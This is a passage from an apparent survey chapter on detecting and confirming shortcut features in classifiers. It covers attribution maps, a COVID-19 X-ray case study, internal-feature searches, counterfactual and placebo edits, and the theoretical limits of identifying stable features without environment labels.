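Achara and colleagues applied this to networks that predict hair colour in CelebA, with gender as the irrelevant feature. The regions tied to the task were mostly hair, and those tied to gender were mostly clothing and background lower in the picture. Of the ten most typical images in one group, nine showed men and eight showed blond people, and the network got nine wrong. That error rate is probably inflated, because they displayed the two groups, out of eight, that had the most errors among their ten most typical images.

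The method needs someone to name the irrelevant feature first, so it is more useful for locating a suspected feature than for discovering a new one. Locating the feature also doesn't prove that the model uses it. When Achara and colleagues masked the regions with the highest shortcut scores, the accuracy gap between groups shrank in some datasets and grew in others.

### A COVID-19 detector that used markers and posture

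Maps worked better in a medical case from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when several research groups reported networks that could detect the disease on chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive and negative images from separate collections, so a network could predict the diagnosis from any consistent difference between the collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt this kind of detector to find out what it had learned.

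Their first dataset combined 408 positive images, taken from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative images from the NIH. Their second, from the Valencia region of Spain, had 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative images from a single hospital. A network trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on the second dataset. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on images from their own sources and poorly on images from other sources, so taking both classes from one region had not solved the problem.

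DeGrave and colleagues first checked other explanations. Simpler models had the same gap. The labels also differed, since published X-rays are likely to show signs of the disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

They then made attribution maps with Expected Gradients. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the markers for left and right, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't normally use any of these to assess COVID-19.

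As a second source of evidence, DeGrave and colleagues trained image generators to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and positive into negative. They also required that an image converted to the other class and back match the original, which discourages needless changes. The generators made the lungs more or less opaque, as real disease would, but they also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The detectors usually assigned the converted images to the new class, which shows that the changes together were enough to switch the classification but doesn't show which changes mattered.

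To test the suspected features separately, they edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where shoulders usually appear in the positive collection. As a control for each edit, they made 1,000 random edits of the same size.

| Edit | Change in the log odds of COVID-19 | Random edits with a larger effect |
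|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Negative image with shoulders moved up | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

A rise of 13.85 in the log odds multiplies the odds by about a million. These figures are for individual images, so they don't give the average effect of a marker. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, the team audited hundreds of slightly different models, so the finding doesn't depend on one training run.

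The shifted test missed part of the problem because positive and negative patients differed in posture in both datasets. A network could therefore use posture and still do well on the other hospitals' images. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the detector's performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but they inferred the share rather than measuring it.

### When nobody knows what to look for

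DeGrave and colleagues knew how the datasets were assembled, and Zech and colleagues had already suggested that networks use the markers on X-rays. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations also work for someone without such clues.

They planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The tasks were estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray and recognising dog breeds. To check whether a model had learned the signal, they took images without it that the model assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how often the model switched to the linked class. They called a model faulty if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal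 if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every signal and class.

They compared attribution maps using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. It gave three scores:

- The *known-signal score* compares the faulty model's map of an image containing the signal with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. High is good.
- The *cause-for-concern score* compares the faulty and normal models' maps of ordinary images. High is bad, because nothing in the faulty model's map would raise suspicion.
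- The *false-alarm score* compares the two models' maps of images containing the signal. High is bad, because a normal model would look faulty.

The table gives the results for hand X-rays. Three of the methods are based directly on gradients, and the fourth, guided backpropagation, alters how gradients pass through the network.

| Score | Tag, three gradient methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three gradient methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
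|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Cause for concern | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag but mostly missed the blur. They also highlighted the tag in normal models that ignored it, so highlighting is not enough to show that a model depends on the tag.

The cause-for-concern scores are less damning than Adebayo and colleagues suggest. By their own rule of thumb, scores from 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the gradient maps of the two models did look different. But a developer usually has no normal version of the model to compare against, and a difference in the maps would not identify the tag.

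Two other kinds of explanation had the same weakness. TCAV measures how the output responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the tag, the stripes and the blur, TCAV detected the first two but not the blur. Testing only medical concepts, such as the wrist, gave no warning. Ranking training images by their influence on a prediction helped only if the user started from an image that contained the signal.

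Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One group learned about the possible signals beforehand and the other did not. These are the median answers:

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, told |
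|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Maps and TCAV made people who had not been told about the signals somewhat less confident in the faulty model, but they did not reject it. Only people who knew about the signals and used TCAV rejected it.

Highlighting the right region may not be enough either. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, a network had learned to tell birds from dogs by their backgrounds, and its maps clearly highlighted the backgrounds. The 54 participants gave a model with this kind of fault a median rating of 2 or 3 on the same scale, depending on the method, and some still recommended it.

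Errors from a shifted test can help with part of this problem. Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the suspected signal and making maps for the class linked to it. If a model relies on a hospital tag, the images it wrongly assigns to the linked class are likely to carry the tag, so maps of those errors are more likely to expose it than maps of randomly chosen images.

### Searching a network's internal features

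A developer with no suspect can also go through a network's internal features one by one. The difficulty is working out what each feature responds to. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, take the features from a separate *robust* network, trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because people find such features easier to recognise. Their method, Barlow, has four steps:

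1. Group the images by correct label or by the tested model's prediction.
2. Select the 20 robust features that carry the most information about whether the model is wrong.
3. Fit a small decision tree that predicts errors from these features, and keep branches that have a high error rate and contain a large share of the errors.
4. Show a person the images that activate the chosen feature most, with heatmaps and with versions that exaggerate the feature.

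For ImageNet pictures of purses, Barlow selected a feature that responds to buckles. The model was wrong on 42 per cent of purses with a low value for this feature and 21 per cent of the others. For pictures that the model labelled as Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, Barlow selected a feature that responds to collars. The model was wrong on 32 per cent of pictures with a low value for that feature and 16 per cent of the others.

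The features come from another network, so these results describe the images the model fails on but don't prove that it uses buckles or collars. People also struggled to describe some features. In a study of 14 machine-learning practitioners who each inspected two groups of images, ten could describe the features in both. Some features mixed concepts, such as sky and wires.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, tie each feature directly to the score for a class. In the last layer, a network multiplies each internal feature φ_j(x) by a weight w_kj and adds up the products to get its score for class k. Let ψ(x) be the list of these products and ψ̄ its average over the training images of that class. Principal component analysis finds the directions v_l in which ψ(x) varies most among those images. The contribution of direction l to the score is

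α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) × ((ψ(x) − ψ̄) · v_l)

and the contributions of all directions add up to the class score, apart from a constant.

For each promising direction, Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey image and changed it to raise α_l. They showed a person the result, the five training images with the highest α_l, and heatmaps of where the direction responds. For hummingbirds, one direction produced a picture of a bird feeder with no bird. About 15 per cent of the hummingbird training images showed feeders.

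Going through all 1,000 ImageNet classes this way took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the list, it contained 322 irrelevant features in 233 classes. An earlier search of single units in a similar network listed more features but missed the feeder, so different searches can find different shortcuts.

Neuhaus and colleagues then looked for real photographs that contained the feature but not the object. Four ImageNet models labelled feeders with no birds as hummingbirds, including one with bees on it, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. Because the researchers selected photographs that the models got wrong, the collection shows that these errors happen but not how often.

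*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP to score how well each of tens of thousands of words matches every image. For each word, the method finds the direction in the tested model's internal features that best predicts the scores, then measures how moving the features along that direction changes the model's answer.

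If two features occur together in the test images, both will correlate with the model's answers, even if the model uses only one. Comparing words with outputs alone can therefore point to the wrong feature, a mistake that the method of Janizek and colleagues avoids. They tested it with simple shapes, reversing a feature's relation to the label between training and test. Their method got the direction of that feature's effect right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a method based on correlations. Their method failed for features defined by position in the image, which attribution maps can handle.

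The names still need checking. For models that judge skin lesions, the important words included "purpura" (bleeding under the skin) and "tattoo", but the images that matched these words best mostly showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. When Janizek and colleagues added ink marks to pictures of plain skin, the predicted chance of cancer generally rose.

### Many hypotheses, few errors

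False alarms are a bigger problem here than with a short list of suspected features, because a developer may test thousands of words or features on a small group of errors. Suppose a model makes 20 errors and a developer tests 1,000 words that are unrelated to the errors, each of which fits 10 per cent of images. The chance that a given word fits at least six of the 20 errors is about 1.1 per cent, so about 11 words would fit that many by chance. Each would seem at least three times as common among the errors as elsewhere.

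The best remedy is to test the surviving words on errors not used in the search. On another 20 errors, the expected number of irrelevant words that pass again is about 0.1. A real shortcut present in half of the errors would have a 98 per cent chance of passing each time. The second sample also gives a fairer estimate of the size of the effect, because chance tends to inflate the first estimate for words that pass.

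A developer can instead require stronger evidence from the first sample. Janizek and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. In the example, a word would have to fit at least 10 of the 20 errors, and the real shortcut would fit fewer than 10 of them 41 per cent of the time. The developer also has to know the number of tests. A person who looks through pictures until something stands out has considered many hypotheses without counting them, so a fresh sample is safer.

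A validation set may contain too few errors to show what they have in common. ImageNet's has only 50 images per class, so a model with a 20 per cent error rate makes an average of ten errors per class. For Barlow, Singla and colleagues instead used the training images, about 1,300 per class. This gives more errors to examine, but a model may behave differently on images it was trained on.

The fresh sample must also be independent. If X-rays of the same patient end up in both halves, a quirk of that patient can show up in both tests. DeGrave and colleagues kept all images of each patient in one part of the data. Achara and colleagues fitted their groups on half of the test images and used them to rank the other half by risk of error. The riskiest 20 per cent contained well over 20 per cent of the errors, so the groups reflected more than chance. But a fresh sample cannot correct a wrong name.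 A group wrongly named "purpura" would probably replicate, because the ink marks would be there again.

### Features that nobody can name

Some shortcuts have no obvious name. In 2022, Gichoya and colleagues reported that networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, including chest X-rays, but could not identify the visual cues the networks use. Such cues may be spread across the whole image. A caption won't include them, and an attribution map may highlight a little of every region.

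A developer can sometimes test for a property that is hard to see. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate the positive from the negative images in a dataset, that difference is available as a shortcut. The networks detected both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. A model could exploit the shortcuts found this way, but the test doesn't show whether a particular model does.

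A developer can also group errors by a recorded attribute, such as the patient's race, sex or hospital, without identifying the visual cue. Comparing error rates across combinations of attribute and diagnosis shows who is affected, and retraining on balanced data tests whether the correlation in the training set is responsible. Achara and colleagues did this for a network that detects fluid around the lungs, which they had trained on data where the diagnosis correlated strongly with sex. The largest accuracy gap between groups was 41 points, compared with 12 points for a network trained on balanced data. In their maps, the shortcut appeared mostly around the breast shadow and below the lungs, but they could measure and reduce the harm without knowing exactly what the network had used there.

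## Changing the feature to see whether the model uses it

A feature can be correlated with a model's answers, or with its errors, even if the model ignores it. If most blond people in a test set wear lipstick, a gender classifier that uses only lipstick will seem to depend on hair colour too. But if a tester changes only the hair colour in each photograph, the classifier's answers will stay the same.

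The recoloured photograph is a *counterfactual edit*, a copy of an input in which one feature is changed but the correct answer should stay the same. Edits come close to Veitch and colleagues' definition of dependence, which compares a model's outputs on the same input with two values of a feature. They are better evidence than a comparison of blond people with black-haired people, because those groups differ in other ways too. But this holds only if the edit changes the suspected feature and nothing else that affects the model's output, which is hard to achieve in practice.

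### Editing features out of sentence pairs

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava automate the search for shortcuts in text classifiers, from guessing what a shortcut might be to editing the text to test that guess. Their main experiment uses the MNLI sentence pairs and two language models trained on them, BERT and the more accurate RoBERTa.

GPT-4o first reads the pairs in batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. Each pattern comes with a one-line test in code that returns true or false for any pair. For example, one test checks whether the hypothesis contains a word such as "never", "no" or "not", and another checks whether it is more than 1.5 times as long as the premise. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns from 5,000 pairs, and 172 remained after duplicates and patterns with faulty tests were removed.

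A statistical filter then selects patterns that correlate with a label. For example, about 53 per cent of pairs with a negation in the hypothesis are contradictions, compared with about 28 per cent of the other pairs. The odds of a contradiction are 0.53/0.47 = 1.13 with a negation and 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 without one, an odds ratio of about 2.9. To pass, a pattern needs an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and a significant result on Fisher's exact test, corrected for the number of patterns tested. It must then pass again on the 30 per cent of pairs held back for this purpose. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten patterns with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.

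Before editing anything, they checked how the models behave when a pattern points to the wrong label. For example, if a hypothesis contains "never" but doesn't contradict the premise, a model that relies on negation should still answer "contradiction" unusually often. All ten patterns passed this check for both models. But the check only compares different sentence pairs, so another feature that often accompanies the pattern could produce the same result.

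For the edits, GPT-4o rewrites a pair to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The computer test confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, works out the label without being told what it should be. If an edit fails, GPT-4o receives the reason and tries again. For each accepted edit, Ravuru and Srivastava measure the change in the model's probability for the label y that is correlated with the pattern:

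Δp = p(y | edited pair) − p(y | original pair)

A paired t-test divides the average change by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the changes and n is the number of edited pairs. Comparing each pair with its own edited copy removes the differences between easy and hard pairs. The model counts as using a pattern if the probability falls by more than 3 points on average and the p-value is below 0.01.

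The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and they confirmed the same patterns in three training runs of each model. The table shows five of the patterns.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change in BERT's probability | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
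| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute words with opposite meanings in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 points | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 points | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

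The pattern with the highest odds ratio was the only one that the edits didn't confirm for either model. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. This pattern is weak evidence for that conclusion, though the conclusion is true in general. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability almost as much as removing negation did, and there were only 27 pairs to test. They calculate that a sample that small had a 34 per cent chance of detecting an effect of this size. An 80 per cent chance at their threshold would take about 120 pairs. The three patterns that only BERT uses are better evidence, because the same edited pairs were enough to detect an effect in BERT.

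Ravuru and Srivastava also tested film reviews, where the filter selected words such as "excellent" and "terrible". The edits confirmed none of the 13 patterns that occurred often enough to test, and the average change was below 1 point. They expected this because sentiment words express what the classifier should detect. The classifier may still use such words, though. The edits had to preserve each review's sentiment, so a review that lost "excellent" still had to express approval in some other way, and the classifier could use that instead.

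To check the edits, a graduate-level reviewer read 100 accepted ones, half from MNLI and half from a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The edits removed the intended feature in 98 cases and kept the correct label in 94. Five of the six failures to keep the label were in MNLI, or 10 per cent of the MNLI edits checked. If a model correctly lowered its probability by 80 points on those pairs, they alone would lower the average by 8 points, about the size of the negation effect. The distortion is probably smaller, because the failures were mild, such as softening "never" to "rarely". But with only 50 MNLI pairs checked, the true failure rate could be from about 3 to 22 per cent.

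Another problem is that several patterns often occur in the same text (three of the ten MNLI patterns, for example, are different measures of word overlap), and GPT-4o removes them together. The change in probability therefore reflects the whole edit, and it overstates each pattern's contribution if they all push the model the same way. In the online comments, edits that removed interjections along with other patterns lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24.3 points. When GPT-4o removed only the interjections, the change was not significant.

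### Changed predictions and score margins

Counting how often an edit changes the model's prediction is simpler than measuring probabilities, but it misses shortcuts that compensate for each other. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives the example of a model that adds up its evidence and is right if the total is positive. The relevant feature contributes 1 and each of two shortcuts contributes 0.8.

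| Shortcuts that point to the wrong class | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 | Right |
| One | 1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1.0 | Right |
| Both | 1 − 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.6 | Wrong |

Changing either shortcut alone lowers the total by 1.6 but never changes the prediction, so a tester who counts changed predictions would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. The drop shows up in the *score margin*, which is the model's raw score for one class minus its highest raw score for any other class, before it converts the scores to probabilities. In an additive model like this one, ranking edits by how much they change the margin also ranks the shortcuts by strength.

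Alavi tested both measurements on a network that tells cats from dogs in small photographs. The training pictures contained eight artificial shortcuts, including a coloured corner patch, a tint and a border, each matching the label 95 per cent of the time. Randomising any one of them changed at most 1.3 per cent of the network's predictions. Counting changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, one shortcut in a fourth run and all eight in the remaining run. Measuring the margin found all eight in every run, over two or three rounds of testing and retraining. The misses were serious because the original network got every picture wrong when all eight shortcuts pointed to the wrong class.

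Measuring the change in probability can also miss a shortcut when the model is nearly certain. In a two-class model, an edit that cut the margin from 10 to 4 would lower the probability only from 99.995 to 98.2 per cent. That drop of less than 2 points is under the 3-point threshold in *UNMASK*.

The margin also has a drawback. A change of 2 has no obvious practical meaning, since it might alter many predictions or none. It makes sense to use the margin to detect dependence, then change several confirmed features at once and count the wrong answers to see how much harm they can do.

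### Placebo edits

Almost any edit moves the margin a little, so a tester needs a baseline. A *placebo edit* is an edit of the same kind and size that leaves the suspected feature's value unchanged. For example, the placebo for a water background replaces one water scene with another, and the placebo for a watermark moves it to a different place. Xiao and colleagues' same-class backgrounds served as placebos in their background swaps, and DeGrave and colleagues' random edits of X-rays served a similar purpose.

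Alavi tested whether a model used a suspected feature by removing it from the 100 pictures of each class that the model classified most confidently and adding it to the 100 with the lowest margins. Alavi then compared the change in margin with the effect of slight blurring or a small change in brightness. When Alavi put placebo edits through the same test, it wrongly confirmed 10 of 30.

The choice of pictures largely explains this. A picture with an unusually high margin probably has several details that happen to raise it. Any large edit will disturb some of them, so the margin tends to fall even if the model doesn't use the suspected feature. Unusually low margins tend to rise for the same reason. Slight blurring changes the pictures too little to reveal this effect.

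Alavi then added a placebo to the comparison and repeated the tests:

| What went through the test | Confirmed with blur and brightness only | Confirmed with a placebo as well |
|---|---|---|
| A second placebo in place of the real edit | 14 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| Features that the model had already been retrained to ignore | 9 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Real edits in the first round | 34 of 34 | 34 of 34 |

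The false confirmations in the second row would have led a developer to repair a shortcut that was already gone. The real edits still passed the placebo comparison because their effects were much larger. In one run on bird photographs, changing the type of background lowered the margin by an average of 8.65 on the pictures the model was most confident about, while swapping in another background of the same type lowered it by 1.87. The difference, 6.78, is a better estimate than 8.65 of how much the type of background matters. Alavi chose the placebo comparison after seeing the first results, so it still needs testing on new data.

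Some edits have no natural placebo. Adding a watermark to a picture without one is an example, because the picture has no watermark to move. Alavi relied on removing existing watermarks, which can be compared with moving them.

Text edits need placebos as well. Alavi's tests on MNLI originally used light paraphrases as the comparison, but a heavier paraphrase explained about half of the confirmed features. *UNMASK* compares each edited pair with the original, so part of the effect it measures may come from the rewriting. A suitable placebo for negation would rewrite the pair just as heavily but keep the negation. RoBERTa responded little to some of the edits, which suggests that the rewriting in them had little effect on it, but BERT may be more sensitive.

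### Moving one attribute of a generated face

Photographs are harder to edit than sentences, because no simple test can confirm that only the eyebrows changed. Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, use a picture generator to avoid editing photographs. Their method, Detect, relies on StyleGAN, a generator that builds each picture from thousands of numbers called style channels. Many of these channels control one visible attribute, such as the lighting or the shape of the eyebrows. For a classifier that decides whether a person is wearing glasses, Detect works as follows:

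1. Generate a random face and compute how sensitive the classifier's score is to each channel.
2. Keep the most sensitive channels in each layer of the generator.
3. Move one channel by a fixed step in the direction that should lower the classifier's confidence, and generate the face again.
4. Keep the channel if the score changes by more than a threshold.
5. Show a vision-language model the original face, the new face and a map of the differences, and ask whether the glasses changed. Take a majority vote over several faces.

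If the glasses didn't change, Detect labels the channel as spurious. Formally, an irrelevant feature is spurious if there is at least one pair of inputs x and x', differing only in that feature, for which

|F(x') − F(x)| > τ

where F is the classifier's raw score for the class under study. This is close to what earlier sections call a shortcut, but a single pair is enough to satisfy it. With thousands of channels and many faces, some will pass the threshold on one unusual face. In their analysis, Chen and colleagues therefore kept only channels that affected more than one face.

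Detect sets the threshold τ to 40 per cent of the original score, which makes the test stricter for confident predictions. A score of 10 has to change by more than 4, but a score of 0.5 only by more than 0.2. Minor attributes can therefore look important for faces near the classifier's decision boundary. Detect also chooses each step to lower the score, so it measures how vulnerable a model is to a deliberately chosen change. Ordinary variation would probably have less effect.

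Chen and colleagues compared two glasses classifiers with almost the same accuracy. They trained all of one, a ResNet50, but only the final layers of the other, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a list of patches.

| | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Influential channels judged relevant | 68 | 39 |
| Influential channels judged spurious | 36 | 56 |
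| Relevant share of channels | 65% | 41% |
| Relevant share of edited faces | 79% | 33% |

The spurious attributes differed too. They included eyebrow height, clothing and frame style for the ResNet50, and lighting and face width for the transformer. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal any of this. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transformer did worse because most of its layers were not adapted to the task. But the two networks also differ in design and earlier training, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

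The channel counts add up to 104 and 95, but Chen and colleagues kept only 94 and 60 channels, so some channels seem to count as both relevant and spurious, including more than half of the transformer's. Either those channels change different things on different faces, or the vision-language model labeled them inconsistently. The shares of edited faces are not affected by this double counting, and they differ even more between the two classifiers.

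For comparison, Chen and colleagues applied SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps, to the same task. The maps repeatedly highlighted the area around the eyes, which includes both the glasses and the eyebrows. Moving the eyebrows while the glasses stay in place can separate their effects on the model.

### Entangled attributes and unnatural pictures

StyleGAN's channels don't separate attributes perfectly. They score 0.75 on a measure where higher means better separation, compared with 0.54 for an earlier layer of the same generator. A channel that adds or removes glasses may also change the eyebrows slightly. Chen and colleagues count such a channel as relevant and ignore the side effect. This avoids calling a relevant feature spurious, but it can hide a shortcut if the classifier was responding to the eyebrows. Larger steps make the intended change easier to see but are more likely to produce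 unnatural faces, so Chen and colleagues chose a step that changed the picture visibly without obvious artefacts. The test also requires a generator that can produce the suspected feature, such as a hospital tag.

An unnatural picture can affect a model in its own right. To test whether a region matters, many methods paint over it in grey or blur it, but then the model may be responding to the grey patch. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, call this missingness bias. They avoid it by deleting patches from the transformer's input without putting anything in their place. The influence of patch k is

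Δ_k = ŷ − ŷ₋ₖ

where ŷ is the model's confidence in the correct class and ŷ₋ₖ is its confidence without that patch. Kang and colleagues divide the average influence of patches outside a box drawn around the object by the average inside it. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model relies more on the surroundings than on the object.

Like an attribution map, deleting one patch at a time shows which parts of the image matter but not which property of those parts the model uses. It can also miss a shortcut that covers many patches. If water fills half the picture, deleting one patch leaves plenty of water for the model to use. The same redundancy kept a count of changed predictions from revealing Alavi's eight shortcuts.

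Image editors that follow written instructions can change real photographs, but they often change the wrong thing. Alavi compared several of these editors on photographs where the object's position and the true background were known. The table gives results for birds on land or water and cars in the city or country. InstructPix2Pix redraws the whole picture, while the other editor in the table repaints only the area outside the object. Alavi used a vision-language model to select which edits to accept.

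| Editor | Photographs | Edits that altered the object | Accepted edits that altered the object | Accepted edits that made the intended change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructPix2Pix | Birds | 79% | 64% | 30% |
| InstructPix2Pix | Cars | 81% | 81% | 42% |
| Repainting outside the object | Birds | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| Repainting outside the object | Cars | 0% | 0% | 79% |

Protecting the object solved the first problem, but many edits still failed to change the background. In Alavi's later tests, only 14 to 43 per cent of accepted edits changed it, although some were meant to change something else. At most 9 per cent of any editor's edits to add or remove a watermark succeeded. Failed edits make a shortcut look weaker. If changing the background lowers the margin by 8 but only a quarter of the edits succeed, the average fall will be about 2. That is close to the placebo effect in the bird photographs,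 so a tester could easily conclude that the model ignores the background.

Accepting edited images automatically is especially risky when a program searches for the edits that affect the model most, because destroying the object is an effective way to change the model's answer. Alavi trained a network to search for influential edits and used CLIP to reject any that removed the cat or dog. In one experiment, the search replaced 70 to 99 per cent of the picture with stripes and other patterns, and CLIP still accepted about three-quarters of the results. CLIP also relies on backgrounds to some extent, so it can have the same weakness it is being used to find.

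Someone therefore has to check a sample of accepted edits to see whether each one changed the feature and kept the correct answer the same. Alavi's procedure checks 50 edits of each kind. Even if all 50 are sound, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of faulty edits is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or 5.8 per cent. The procedure discards a kind of edit if this limit exceeds 15 per cent, partly because faulty edits do more harm if a developer later trains on them.

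## Deciding whether a feature is irrelevant

Edits can show that a model uses hair colour, but not whether it should. In *UNMASK*'s film reviews, the word "excellent" correlated with approval, and a sentiment classifier ought to respond to it. After confirming that a model uses a feature, someone still has to decide whether the correct answer depends on it. More data of the same kind will not settle this, as Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) show in *ZIN* with a small example and then a general proof.

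### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose each image shows a digit with one of two shapes and one of two colours, and has one of two labels. The shape agrees with the label 75 per cent of the time and the colour 85 per cent. Half the images come from each of two environments (sources or settings, such as two hospitals), but nobody recorded which image came from which.

In one explanation, shape is the stable feature and determines the label with 25 per cent noise in both environments. Colour follows the label, matching it 80 per cent of the time in environment A and 90 per cent in environment B. In the other explanation, colour determines the label with 15 per cent noise, and shape follows the label, matching it 80 per cent of the time in A and 70 per cent in B.

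To find how often both features agree with the label, multiply the two rates in each environment and take the average. If shape is stable, this gives 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 and 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, which average 0.6375. If colour is stable, it gives 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 and 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595, which also average 0.6375. The other rows work the same way (all figures are percentages):

| Which features agree with the label | Shape stable: A | B | Pooled | Colour stable: A | B | Pooled |
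|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | 67.5 | 63.75 | 68 | 59.5 | 63.75 |
| Shape only | 15 | 7.5 | 11.25 | 12 | 10.5 | 11.25 |
| Colour only | 20 | 22.5 | 21.25 | 17 | 25.5 | 21.25 |
| Neither | 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.75 |

The pooled columns are identical. A million more images would only estimate the same four numbers more precisely.

Lin and colleagues prove that the problem in this example is general. For any distribution of inputs and labels pooled from several environments, another process generates exactly the same distribution but has different stable features, some of which were unstable in the original process. A method that uses only inputs and labels therefore needs an extra assumption to choose between the two processes.

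They tested this on handwritten digits by building one dataset for each explanation. In both test sets, the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10 per cent of the time. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on the stable feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| Plain training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
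| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

IRM (invariant risk minimisation) penalises a model if the best final classifier for its internal features differs between environments. EIIL doesn't need environment labels. It splits the data into environments between which an ordinarily trained model's predictions are least consistent, then applies IRM. LfF gives more weight to examples that a simpler network gets wrong.

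The two training sets have the same pooled distribution, so EIIL probably learned much the same model from both. Its training accuracies were 72.5 and 74.0 per cent. EIIL relied on shape both times, which was right for one test and wrong for the other. Plain training relied on colour both times, with the opposite result.

EIIL assumes that plain training relies on the wrong feature. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, tested this assumption by varying how many labels were flipped at random in a dataset where shape was the stable feature. When more than 20 per cent were flipped, colour predicted the labels better than shape did, so plain training relied on colour and EIIL did at least as well as IRM. When fewer than 10 per cent were flipped, shape was the better predictor, so plain training did well and EIIL failed, a limitation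 Creager acknowledges.

Whoever builds a shifted test also assumes that a particular feature shouldn't matter. Reversing the colours gives a colour-based model a very low score, but reversing the shapes does the same to a shape-based model.

### What breaks the tie

In this example, we can tell which feature is stable by using environment labels to compare the two environments. If shape is stable, it agrees with the label 75 per cent of the time in both environments, while colour's agreement rises from 80 to 90 per cent. If colour is stable, it agrees with the label 85 per cent of the time in both, while shape's agreement falls from 80 to 70 per cent.

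If nobody recorded the environments, side information such as the date or place of a photograph may help to reconstruct them. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses side information Z to find the split of the data that best exposes unstable features, and penalises the model for relying on them. They prove that, given some technical assumptions, ZIN works exactly when two conditions hold. Here H(Y | A) is the uncertainty left about the label Y once A is known, and ρ(Z) is a way of splitting the data according to Z.

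- For the stable features X_v and every possible split, H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v). Once you know the stable features, the side information tells you nothing more about the label.
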